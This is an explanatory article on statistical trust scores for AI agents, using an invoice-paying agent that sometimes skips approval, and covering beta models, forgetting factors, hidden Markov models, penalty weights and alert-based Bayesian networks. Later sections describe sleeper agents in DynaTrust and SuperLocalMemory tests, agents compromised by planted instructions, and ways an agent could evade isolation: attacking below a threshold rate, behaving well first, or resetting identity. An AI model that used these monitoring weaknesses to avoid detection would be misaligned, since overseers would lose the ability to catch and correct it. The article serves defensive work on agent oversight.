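lower bound = [q + z²/2n − z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The lower end of the Wilson interval is 0.70 for 18 good runs out of 20 and 0.82 for 189 out of 218. These values are nearly the same as the lower ends of the credible intervals. A credible interval contains the rate with 95% probability, given the prior, whereas Wilson's is a confidence interval, which uses no prior and is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated uses.

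Several comparisons for small samples favour these methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one based on the beta distribution. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson's interval and one based on the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), gave the best balance between accuracy and narrowness on simulated yes-or-no data.

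*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses Wilson's lower bound as "conservative trust" for high-stakes decisions. Its ordinary trust value is the share of correct outcomes, or 0.5 for an agent with no outcomes yet. After one correct outcome, the ordinary value rises from 0.5 to 1, while Wilson's lower bound is 0.21. Under the beta model, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. A program that started an agent at 0.5 and then switched to the lower bound would therefore lower the agent's score after its first correct outcome.

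A lower bound understates how often an agent is expected to succeed. The bound is 70% for the agent with 18 good runs out of 20, but nobody expects its success rate to be that low. A company should therefore use the mean to forecast how many of the next hundred payments will lack approval. The bound is more useful for avoiding the approval of an agent that looks good only because its record is short.

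### What a clean record proves

Companies hope to see no violations at all. After n clean runs, the uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(n + 1, 1), and the probability that the agent's violation rate is above some limit ε has a simple form:

P(violation rate > ε) = (1 − ε)^(n+1)

To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,994 clean runs, the smallest n for which 0.999^(n+1) is at most 0.05. If the agent makes twenty payments a month in the $25,000 to $50,000 range, reaching that number would take more than twelve years.

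A calculation without priors gives almost the same answer. If the true failure rate were ε, the probability of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this falls below 0.05 at 2,995 runs. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is that n clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence.

The score itself rises much sooner, reaching 0.999 after 998 clean runs, when the probability that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 is only 0.63. At that score, the company expects an average of one violation per thousand runs but may not have good evidence that the rate is that low or lower.

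Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, applied this reasoning to a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, so the rule can't distinguish a flawless agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next run fails is still only 1/12. They calculate that a company needs 29 clean runs if it can tolerate a 10% failure rate, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%.

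The 95% also applies to each agent separately, so if a company gave this test to 100 agents, all slightly worse than its limit, it should expect to pass about five of them.

In Taneja and Weber's system, a rejection resets the agent's count to zero. An agent that fails exactly 10% of the time would therefore need 202 human approvals on average to reach 29 in a row. The beta model keeps the earlier runs. With one violation on record, the company in the first example would need about 4,700 runs in total instead of 2,994. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that a beta model would require fewer human approvals, but they keep the reset partly because an auditor can check the decision by counting.

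Clean records are harder to interpret when the harm takes several steps. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task by splitting it into milestones and starting the agent just before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones, where the agent failed all ten tests at each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Their basic bound allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures come from the same forty failed tests, so the record alone doesn't determine how safe the agent is.

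Their result also assumes that at each milestone the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the tests, and the tests can't check that assumption.

### How much depends on the prior

The figure of about 3,000 runs depends on the uniform prior. The table compares this prior with three others. In each prior, the first number is for good runs and the second for bad ones.

| Prior | Score before any runs | Score after 18 good and 2 bad runs | Clean runs needed for 95% probability of a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 |
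|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.864 | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½,½) | 0.50 | 0.881 | about 1,920 |
| Agents that often break rules, Beta(7.7, 2.3) | 0.77 | 0.857 | about 5,200 |
| Agents that rarely break rules, Beta(999,1) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1,996 |

Statisticians often treat the first two priors as neutral, and both start the score at 0.5. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), for example, uses the Jeffreys prior to compare game-playing programs. After twenty runs the two scores differ by less than 0.02. But the Jeffreys prior cuts the number of clean runs needed to support a claim that violations are rare by about a third, because it puts more probability on rates very close to 0 and 1.

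The third prior is based on *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), in which the four best models broke a rule in 22% to 24% of the runs they answered. This prior has a mean violation rate of 23% and, as an illustration, the weight of ten runs. A company that starts from it needs far more evidence before it can believe that the rate is 1 in 1,000. The company might object that agents have more reason to break rules in a benchmark than when handling its own invoices, and it could be right. But then it should say which agents and tasks it is using for comparison instead.

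The fourth prior has the opposite problem. After two violations in twenty payments, the agent still has a score of 0.997. If agents of this kind really broke the rule once in a thousand payments, the chance of two violations in twenty would be roughly 1 in 5,000, so a sensible auditor would conclude that this agent isn't like the others. The score doesn't reflect this because the prior has the weight of a thousand runs, and twenty new ones barely change it.

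### What to give a new agent

Many systems start every new agent at 0.5. *A multi-agent trust framework for fusing subjective opinions with imperfect understanding*, by Wilkins, Cvijic and Faber, is about sharing data on satellites. It treats 0.5 as no opinion, anything higher as optimism and anything lower as pessimism. As with Hood's neutral band, that doesn't work for a score meant as a probability.

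Starting from the records of similar agents makes more sense. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) presents StereoTrust, a model that sorts past partners into groups by their features and uses each group's record to judge a newcomer. The model was tested on Epinions, a website where people reviewed products. A reviewer's usual subjects gave a decent first guess about the quality of a new review, so a music enthusiast was likely to write a better review of a jazz album than a fan of handheld games was. Adding some information about people's past behavior improved the guesses. For an invoice agent, the features could be its underlying model, its instructions and the tools it can use.

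The company also has to decide how many runs the prior should be worth. It is tempting to use the total number of runs by similar agents, but what matters is how much those agents differ from each other. If their true success rates have mean m and variance v, the matching beta prior has a weight of:

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Suppose similar agents violate the rule on 1% of payments on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The formula gives a prior worth about 24 runs, even if the company has a million payments on file. The new agent then starts at 0.99 and falls to about 0.95 after 18 good runs and 2 bad ones. If the similar agents had almost identical violation rates, the prior would be worth many more runs. In practice, the company has to estimate the spread from limited records, and it should remove the variation due to chance, or the agents will look more different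 than they are.

A starting score can also give an agent's owner a reason to discard a bad history. Jøsang and Ismail warn that someone with a poor reputation can change names and start over. Their system assumes that some other mechanism keeps identities fixed.

### When counting is enough

All of these calculations use only the total numbers of good and bad runs and ignore their order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that this is justified when the scorer treats outcomes as exchangeable, meaning that she assigns the same probability to every sequence with the same number of good and bad runs. For example, she must consider eighteen approvals followed by two violations exactly as likely as two violations followed by eighteen approvals.

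De Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of any length, the scorer's probabilities must have the form:

P(a particular sequence with r good and s bad runs) = ∫ p^r × (1 − p)^s dF(p)

Here F is some probability distribution over p. If she thinks the order of the runs carries no information, she must reason as if the agent had a fixed but unknown success rate and the runs were independent given that rate. She doesn't have to believe that the agent actually has such a rate.

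The theorem doesn't require F to be a beta distribution. People usually choose one because it makes updating easy and can take many shapes. The auditors' two hypotheses from the first section, that the agent follows either the new rule or the old one, also make the payments exchangeable, but with an F that allows only two success rates. A single smooth beta distribution describes that F rather badly.

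Exchangeability is plausible when the process that produces the outcomes stays the same. Wang and Singh give the example of an airline, whose service depends on its aircraft, lounges and staff training. These change slowly, so a passenger can treat the airline's behaviour as roughly stable. An agent's record can violate this assumption in several ways.

The order of outcomes matters most obviously when an agent is updated. Suppose the invoice agent made 18 approved payments, its operator installed a new model, and the next two payments lacked approval. The beta model ignores the order and gives a score of 0.864. If the auditors start again from the uniform prior at the update, they get 0.25. Neither score is quite right, since the new model probably shares some of the old one's behavior.

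Learning can produce the reverse pattern. If the agent made its two mistakes at the start, stored a note about the approval rule and then made 18 correct payments, the full record again gives 0.864, but the payments since the note give 0.95. A scorer who suspects either kind of change can give old runs less weight, using methods covered in the next section.

The task may change too. If the agent moves from paying domestic suppliers to paying foreign ones, its old payments aren't interchangeable with its new ones. The auditors can keep separate counts for each kind of payment, so that outcomes only need to be exchangeable within each kind. But each count then contains less evidence. If twenty payments are divided evenly among ten kinds, each count has only two, and each score depends mostly on the prior.

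Violations may also come in clusters. One outdated document could cause every payment on a Tuesday to skip Procurement, and twenty such payments provide little more evidence about the agent than one would. Taneja and Weber therefore regard their required numbers of clean runs as minimums. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which one hidden fact determines whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If they succeed in 1% of campaigns, the chance of two successes in a row is 1%, compared with 0.01% if attempts were independent.

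The last problem is that the selection of runs for the record may depend on how they are likely to turn out. Auditors may pick payments that look suspicious, which makes the agent seem worse than it is, or a company may send it only simple invoices, which makes it seem better. Taneja and Weber found this problem in their own system, where only runs that a person has approved count towards independence. Suppose an agent prepares 5% of its payments without the proper approval and a careful reviewer stops every one. All the payments that go out will be clean, so even a thousand of them would be evidence of the reviewer's quality rather than the agent's. Once the company removes the reviewer, the violation rate will rise from zero to 5%.

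The company can avoid part of this problem by scoring the agent's proposals, including every payment the reviewer stopped. But the company still can't tell from proposals how the agent behaves without a reviewer.

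## Scores for agents that change

A beta score adjusts slowly when an agent changes because it weights old and new outcomes equally. Restarting the count after each change avoids this but discards evidence that may still be relevant.

A scorer can account for changes in an agent by letting old evidence fade or by modelling the change itself. Several recent systems also give each failure more weight than a success, which makes the score fall faster but changes what it means.

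### Forgetting old outcomes

The simplest method is to multiply both counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome:

after a good run: r ← λr + 1, s ← λs

after a bad run: r ← λr, s ← λs + 1

The latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of recent outcomes the score reflects. With λ = 0.95, that number is 20, and an outcome loses half its weight after 13 or 14 more. The score is still (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), because only the counts r and s are discounted, not the uniform prior.

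The table applies this to two agents, each with 18 approved payments and 2 violations. One got worse after an update, and the other committed its violations at the start.

| Forgetting factor λ | Memory in outcomes | Highest possible score | 18 good runs, then 2 bad | 2 bad runs, then 18 good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | unlimited | 1 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
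| 0.95 | 20 | 0.955 | 0.801 | 0.880 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.857 | 0.597 | 0.851 |

Stronger forgetting separates the two agents more clearly, but it also discards good evidence, so the improved agent scores lower at λ = 0.80 than at λ = 0.95.

Limited memory caps the score. At λ = 0.95, a perfect record counts as at most 20 good runs, so the score can't exceed 21/22, or about 0.955. If the company required 0.96 before letting the agent pay alone, no agent would ever qualify. Limited memory also restricts evidence that violations are rare. After a million clean payments, the scorer would still assign a probability of 0.999^21, or 98%, to a violation rate above 1 in 1,000.

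Letting the prior fade along with the counts would remove the ceiling but make the score overconfident. After 100 clean payments at λ = 0.95, the score would be 0.9997, although the remaining evidence would be equivalent to only about 20 payments.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give an example of how quickly a fading score can change. After five good runs with λ = 0.5, the fading score is 0.75 and the ordinary beta score is 0.86. One failure then lowers the fading score to just under 0.5, but the ordinary score only to 0.75. They also note that Jøsang and Ismail ran simulations with λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.7. Those values cap the score at 0.92 and 0.81, which might be enough for choosing between online sellers but not for deciding whether an agent may spend money unsupervised.

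### Where an idle agent's score should go

With this rule, old evidence fades only when new evidence arrives. Some systems also let it fade with time, so the scorer has to decide what an idle agent's score should drift towards.

The score of Huang and colleagues, discussed earlier, drifts towards zero, as does trust in another model, described by Liu. At each step, this model centres its forecast of the agent's trustworthiness on a fixed fraction of the previous value. One study set that fraction to 0.85. Without new evidence, the forecast would then lose more than half its value in five steps, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1.

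The shared-memory system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from November 2026, uses a neutral value instead, with a half-life of 30 days:

score now = 0.5 + (last score − 0.5) × ½^(days/30)

If scores decay towards 0.5 with a half-life of one month, an agent with a score of 0.9 and no new outcomes falls to 0.7 after a month and to 0.6 after two. An inactive agent with a score of 0.2 rises to 0.35 after a month and to 0.46 after three, so it can partly repair a bad reputation by doing nothing. If the scores decayed towards zero with the same half-life, the first agent would be at 0.45 after a month and the second at 0.1.

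The success rate of similar agents, say 0.99 for invoice agents, is a better target than 0.5, just as it is a better starting score for a new agent. A company may reasonably object that an agent with a string of violations could then get back to 0.99 by sitting idle for a year. An agent with the same model, instructions and tools as last year hasn't become a typical agent just because time has passed. Time matters only because it makes unnoticed changes more likely, and the company can often check whether anyone has changed the agent.

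The result also depends on whether the scorer fades the score or the counts behind it. The two agents from the previous section both scored 0.864, one with 20 payments on record and the other with 218. The 30-day formula would lower both scores to 0.682 after a month. If the counts halved instead, the first agent would fall to 0.833 and the second only to 0.860, because the second has much more evidence. Fading the counts also widens the credible interval, which shows readers that the evidence is getting old.

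The system's three evaluations either held trust at 0.5 or estimated it from training data, so they give little evidence about whether 30 days is a good half-life.

### When forgetting helps

Choosing a forgetting factor means guessing how fast the agent changes. To work out how much error a wrong guess causes, ElSalamouny and colleagues assumed that an agent moves by chance between several hidden states, each with its own success rate. They derived a formula for the expected squared difference between the fading beta score and the agent's true chance of success on the next run, given a long record.

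The main example has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Before each run, the agent either stays in its current state or moves to one of the other three at random. The agent's stability is the probability that it stays.

If the agent never changes state, forgetting only makes the score less accurate. ElSalamouny and colleagues proved that the error in this case shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1, where the score becomes the ordinary beta score. In their example, forgetting also fails when stability is below 0.5. The agent has usually changed state before the next run, so its latest outcomes are a poor guide and the long-run average is the best forecast.

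Forgetting helps when the agent stays in one state for a long time before changing, but the best forgetting factor λ depends heavily on how long it stays. Applying their formula to the four-state example gives a best λ of about 0.6 at a stability of 0.9, about 0.87 at 0.99 and about 0.95 at 0.999. At a stability of 0.99, the expected squared error is 0.021 with the best factor and 0.080 with λ = 0.99. Always forecasting 0.5 would give an error of 0.141.

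An earlier rule of thumb sets λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of runs over which behaviour stays constant. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that nobody had explained how to estimate m. Their formula suggests that the rule can go wrong even when m is known. At a stability of 0.99, the agent stays in each state for about 100 runs on average, so the rule gives λ = 0.99. The error is then almost four times what it would be with the best λ, because a memory that long usually includes outcomes from an earlier state.

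These figures come from states that range from certain success to certain failure. When the states are more alike, the scorer needs a longer memory, because it takes more runs to tell them apart. The analysis also assumes that agents jump between a fixed set of states. If they do, though, the scorer could model those states directly.

### Modelling the change itself

A hidden Markov model can represent an agent that changes. It has a state that nobody can observe but that affects what people do observe. At each step, the state may change, with a probability that depends only on the current state.

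Suppose the invoice agent has two states. In the reliable state it violates the approval rule on 1% of payments, and in the compromised state on 30%. Before each payment, a reliable agent has a 0.001 chance of becoming compromised, perhaps because someone has planted a malicious instruction in its files. A compromised agent stays compromised. The scorer keeps only c, the probability that the agent is compromised, which starts at 0.01.

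Each payment takes two steps. The scorer first allows for the chance that the agent has just changed:

c′ = c + 0.001 × (1 − c)

This raises c from 0.01 to 0.011. The scorer then applies Bayes' rule to the outcome. After a violation:

new c = 0.30c′ / (0.30c′ + 0.01(1 − c′))

After an approved payment, 0.70 and 0.99 take the place of 0.30 and 0.01.

One violation raises c to about 25%, and a second one in a row raises it to 91%. To get a trust score, the scorer averages the two violation rates, weighted by the probability of each state, and subtracts the result from 1. This score is the probability that the next payment has its approval. It starts at 0.987 and falls to 0.917 after the first violation and 0.726 after the second. By contrast, a beta score built on 200 clean payments would still be 0.985 after the same two violations.

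That comparison slightly favours the hidden Markov model, because the model starts with c at 1% instead of with a long clean record. If the 200 clean payments had been included, c would have settled at about 0.24%. It can't fall any lower, since the agent might always have changed just before the latest payment. The two violations would raise c first to 9% and then to 76%, giving a score of 0.77. The model still reacts far more strongly than the beta score, because it includes the possibility that the agent has changed state since the 200 clean payments.

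In this model, a failure also counts more than a success, without anyone having to choose a penalty. A violation multiplies the odds that the agent is compromised by 0.30/0.01 = 30, while an approved payment multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. So it takes about ten approved payments to cancel one violation.

Forgetting also follows from the model. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) discusses the result that the influence of the starting belief fades exponentially fast in such a model if the agent can get from any state to any other in some fixed number of steps and every outcome is possible in every state. The invoice model fails the first condition because a compromised agent never recovers, but adding a small chance of repair would satisfy it. Even without that change, the starting belief soon matters little if payments are clean.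 After 20 clean payments, an auditor who started at 1% would be at 0.24%, and one who started at 50% would be at 0.34%.

The model can use other information about when changes are likely. Suppose the scorer knows that the operator has just installed a new model and raises the chance of a switch from 0.001 to 0.05 for that one payment. If two violations then came straight after the update, following a long clean record, the first would raise c to 62% and the second to 98%, instead of 9% and 76%. A fixed forgetting factor can't use this information, although a scorer could discount the counts by hand whenever the agent changes.

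The main weakness of the hidden Markov model is that someone has to specify the states. Suppose the agent has changed in an unforeseen way and now violates the rule on 5% of payments. Each violation is still strong evidence that the agent is compromised, but violations are rare enough for the approved payments to outweigh them. With these settings, the evidence favours the reliable state on average whenever the true violation rate is below about 9%. The model would therefore usually classify this agent as reliable, even though it breaks the rule five times as often as a reliable agent should. An ordinary beta score doesn't rely on predefined states and would eventually settle at 0.95.

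Adding a third state with a 5% violation rate would help, but each new state requires more guesses. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist for estimating the rates from data. But these algorithms need examples of the agent in each state, and a company may never have seen its invoice agent compromised.

### Trust among vehicles and drones

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applies the same cycle of prediction and update to vehicles and roadside sensors that pool their observations. An attacker who controls one of them can report nonexistent cars or omit real ones. MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, keeps a separate beta distribution for trust in each agent and each object on the shared map. The hidden state is therefore a value between 0 and 1, rather than either reliable or compromised.

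Hallyburton and Pajic built several versions of the prediction step. One moves both numbers of the beta distribution a small fraction of the way back to their starting values. This is the same calculation as forgetting with a fixed prior, applied at each time step. Another moves the mean towards 0.5, much like the 30-day formula. A third keeps the mean and changes only the distribution's spread, so an idle agent can keep its score while the score becomes more uncertain.

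The update is harder, because no sensor measures trust. MATE compares each agent's report with what the agent should have seen. It uses laser-scanner data to work out which parts of the street each agent can see, so that missing a car behind a truck doesn't count against an agent. If an agent with a trust of 0.9 reports an object, the object's good count rises by 0.9, and if the agent should have seen the object but didn't report it, the bad count rises by that amount instead. Agents then gain or lose trust depending on whether their reports agree with the objects the system trusts.

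Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in a driving simulator, using four agents at a busy junction. They first tried several thousand combinations of settings on hundreds of randomly generated attacks, and then used the chosen settings in three case studies:

- One agent reported fake objects that stayed in place. MATE removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had added to the shared map.
- Two of the four agents reported fake objects that moved around. MATE cut the error by 76% on average.
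- One agent left out two real objects. The shared map hardly suffered, because the other agents could see them, but MATE still lowered its trust in the agent quickly.

*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (2025) applied the method to 25 simulated drones. When the attack began, the share of reported objects that were real fell, whether or not the drones used trust scores. With the scores, it recovered to nearly its earlier level once the system had identified the attackers. The initial drop is hard to avoid because the scores can't change until some false reports have come in.

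Both systems need agents that can check each other. If a drone's view doesn't overlap with the others', they can't check its reports. Several attackers who report the same fake car can confirm one another. A wrong prior is especially harmful when there are few drones. An invoice agent usually works alone, so the company would have to get evidence about it from audits instead.

### Punishing failures more than rewarding successes

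MATE also has a setting that gives bad evidence extra weight. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that an agent should need a lot of consistent behaviour to earn trust but only a little inconsistency to lose it. Many designers share this view, and the usual way to act on it is to multiply each failure by a penalty Ψ:

after a good run: α ← α + 1

after a bad run: β ← β + Ψ

The score is still α/(α + β). With a penalty of 10, one violation has the same effect as ten would in the ordinary beta model.

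The penalty doesn't wear off as evidence accumulates. If the agent's true success rate is p, then after n runs α is about np and β is about nΨ(1 − p), and the starting values hardly matter. The n cancels, and the score settles at:

limit = p / (p + Ψ(1 − p))

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and the penalty is 10, its score settles at 0.95 / (0.95 + 10 × 0.05), or 0.655. More evidence won't bring the score closer to 0.95. With the same penalty, the score settles at 0.908 for an agent with a 99% success rate and at 0.474 for one with a 90% success rate.

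So the score no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds. A manager who reads 0.655 as a probability will expect about 35 violations in the next hundred payments, when the correct expectation is 5. The beta distribution around the score is also wrong, because the update counts each violation as ten observations. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that their weighted update is no longer exactly Bayesian, but say it better matches the intuition about how trust grows.

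If the penalty is constant and known, the scorer can undo it, because the true odds of success are Ψ times the odds that the score implies. With a penalty of 10, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a success rate of 81%, so a rule that isolates agents below 0.3 leaves active some agents that fail on almost a fifth of runs. It would be clearer to estimate the success rate without a penalty and consider how harmful a failure would be when deciding what the agent may do.

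The penalty also has little effect on the score of an agent that behaves well for a long time and then starts committing violations. After 200 clean payments from a uniform prior, two violations with a penalty of 10 lower the score from 0.995 to 0.905. It would take 47 violations in a row to bring the score below 0.3. A larger penalty doesn't reduce the weight of the old record, and the order of the outcomes still doesn't affect the score.

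### DynaTrust and the slow fall of a sleeper agent

*DynaTrust*, from March 2026, uses this kind of penalty against sleeper agents, which behave normally until triggered. It protects teams of language-model agents that write software together. A small model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. Doubtful instructions go to a jury of other agents, whose votes count in proportion to their trust scores and stated confidence. The verdict updates the sender's score, with a penalty that the paper describes only as much greater than 1. If the score falls below about 0.3, the system isolates the agent and replaces it with a copy that has a clean memory.

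The researchers tested it with four agent frameworks and five language models, mixing ordinary programming tasks and harmful instructions in a ratio of five to one. These are the averages, leaving out attacks that the language models refused by themselves:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolate at the first failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
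| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

AgentShield, an existing defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7% of attacks. Waiting for a pattern, rather than isolating agents immediately, lowered DynaTrust's block rate by about two percentage points and avoided most of the false alarms.

Much of the protection comes from the screening and the jury, though. When the researchers removed only the running trust score, the system still blocked about 80% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless tasks. Including the score raised the share of attacks blocked by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by two thirds.

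In a 100-turn case study that included 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's score dropped at each attack and partly recovered in between. It crossed the threshold only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226, so the agent stayed in the team for more than two thirds of the experiment. Screening could still block individual attacks during that time, so they may not all have succeeded.

The formula for the limit may explain why this could take so long. With a penalty of 10, the score of an agent that attacks on a fifth of its turns settles at 0.286, barely below the threshold. If it attacks on a tenth, its score settles at 0.474, and the system might never isolate it. The actual penalty may be higher, but with any fixed penalty, there is some rate at which an agent can keep attacking indefinitely without being isolated.

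The replacement also deserves some suspicion, even though its score reached about 0.95 within three turns and it correctly blocked an attack at turn 89. Giving it a clean record makes sense if the problem was in the old agent's memory, but if the trigger is in the language model itself, a replacement running on the same model will have it too.

### Fixed increments that borrow the name of Bayes

Some systems change the score by a set amount after each event. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a shared memory for AI agents that blocks an agent from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3. The aim is to stop agents from planting false information that others will later rely on. Every agent starts at 1, and each signal changes the score as follows:

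new score = old score + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals so far. For example, the step δ is +0.01 for consistent writing, −0.02 for contradicting earlier entries and −0.03 for content that someone has flagged.

Bhardwaj calls this a Bayesian trust model, but the rule doesn't apply Bayes' theorem. It has no likelihood ratio, so a contradiction would lower the score by the same amount even if honest agents contradicted earlier entries as often as malicious ones. Steps like these can work as a simple alarm, as long as nobody reads the score as a probability.

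The steps also shrink as the record grows, which is the opposite of forgetting. A new agent falls below 0.3 after about 42 contradictory writes in a row. An agent that has already sent 100 signals needs 84, even if its score is still 1. An attacker could therefore slow the defence by behaving well first.

The evaluation in the same paper uses a different rule. The score is the mean of a beta distribution that starts at Beta(2,1), so the initial score is 0.667. In the sleeper-agent test, the agent worked normally for 100 operations and then injected contradictory content for another 100. Bhardwaj reports that its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to block it.

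Counting each operation once wouldn't produce these numbers. The score would be 102/103, or 0.99, after the normal phase and 102/203, or 0.50, at the end, still well above the blocking threshold. The evaluation must have weighted the operations in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The published rule with fixed steps would lower the same agent's score from 1 to about 0.19, if each bad operation counted as one contradictory write and the score were capped at 1. That is also low enough to block the agent, but the reported test didn't use that rule.

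## Combining many signals with Bayesian networks

Most of the scores so far depend on someone judging whether each run went well. The invoice company's auditors check only a sample of payments, so the scorer has only telemetry for the rest. The telemetry contains many weaker signs of how a payment went, and a Bayesian network can combine them into one probability that it went well.

### What the telemetry contains

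The basic entry in an agent's log is a tool call, a request the agent sends to other software, such as a database lookup or a payment. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses data an outsider can record without seeing the agent's reasoning: what the agent sent to each tool, whether the call succeeded and the type of any error. A company that runs the agent can also log refused requests, the time, the kind of task, how sensitive the data was and the agent's model version.

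The company can then look for departures from the agent's usual behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks for tool calls in the wrong order, such as paying an invoice before requesting approval. It also checks for calls that are inconsistent in meaning, such as requesting approval for one supplier and then paying another, even though the order is right.

Most of these entries have both a worrying explanation and a harmless one:

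| What the log shows | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system refused a request | The agent tried to exceed its authority | Nobody gave the agent a permission it needs |
| Errors became more frequent | The new model version misuses a tool | The supplier database was down |
| The agent skipped its usual lookup | It ignored the procedure | It had looked up the same supplier a minute earlier |
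| The agent opened a supplier's bank details | Someone has hijacked it | The supplier had changed banks |
| The agent made a payment at 3 a.m. | Someone has hijacked it | The company runs large batches overnight |

Even a recorded result can mislead. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent that makes up a plausible value gets the same test score as one that calculates it. A failing score may also be due to a fault in the test.

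### Learning from a fallible alert

A detector is a program that turns log entries into alerts. Its alerts are noisy labels, meaning they are sometimes wrong. The hit rate is the share of violations that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of proper payments that do.

Suppose 1% of payments are violations, and a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The prior odds of a violation are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99, which is a probability of 15%.

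This is lower than many people would expect from a detector that catches 90% of violations, because proper payments are so common. If 100 of 10,000 payments are violations, the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 495 of the other 9,900 payments (5%), so only 90 of the 585 alerts are real. If there is no alert, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, and the probability of a violation falls to about 0.1%.

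A scorer that counted each alert as a violation would therefore be far too harsh. With these rates the agent's score would settle at 0.94, although 99% of its payments are proper. Even an agent that never broke the rule would settle at 0.95. The scorer can correct for this if the rates are known:

violation rate = (share of payments with an alert − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

The best way to find a detector's rates is to compare its alerts with audited payments. If there are few audits, the scorer can estimate the rates from how several detectors agree and disagree. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, first guesses the true labels from the detectors' votes, then uses those guesses to estimate how often each detector errs, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested it on 300 network traffic records on which honest detectors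 disagreed. Both Dawid–Skene and a simpler vote weighted by reliability were right at least 99% of the time.

A detector's rates may not hold in a new setting. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites database-query checkers whose scores fell from almost 0.8 to about 0.66 on databases with unfamiliar structures. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector tuned on domestic invoices might also get worse when the agent starts paying foreign suppliers.

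### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same rates, and both raise an alert about one payment. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the scorer can multiply the odds by 18 again, which raises the probability of a violation from 15% to 77%. But if the second detector always repeats the first one's output, its alert adds no information, and the probability stays at 15%.

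Even partial copying removes most of the new detector's value. If it copies the old detector half the time and works independently otherwise, it will repeat a correct alert 95% of the time and a false one 52.5% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is then only about 1.8, and the probability of a violation is 25%.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* notes that models from different providers make correlated errors and that models acting as judges rate their own output more favorably. A company that uses language models to check agents could therefore buy checkers from three vendors and get little more protection than from one. Correlated errors also undermine the Dawid–Skene method, which in its usual form treats agreement between detectors as a sign that they are right.

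One crude remedy is to give each piece of evidence less weight. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses a language model as a fallible sensor. The model estimates the probability of each hidden situation, and ordinary software combines these estimates with a prior. A setting called η controls how much the estimates count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

A common way to apply such a setting is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power η. With η = 0.5, each alert's ratio of 18 shrinks to about 4.2. The ratios of two identical alerts then multiply back to 18 and give the correct 15%. But a single alert raises the probability to only 4%, and two independent alerts give 15% instead of 77%, so it is better to model why the alerts agree.

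### A network for the invoice agent

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends directly on another. The arrows must never form a loop. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

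P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks partly because they make a modeller's assumptions clear. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means one variable has no direct effect on another.

A small network for one payment could have seven yes-or-no variables. Four of them have no parents, and all the numbers here are invented:

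- The invoice is hard to process (20%).
- The agent runs on the new model version (50%).
- The invoice contains a malicious instruction (1%).
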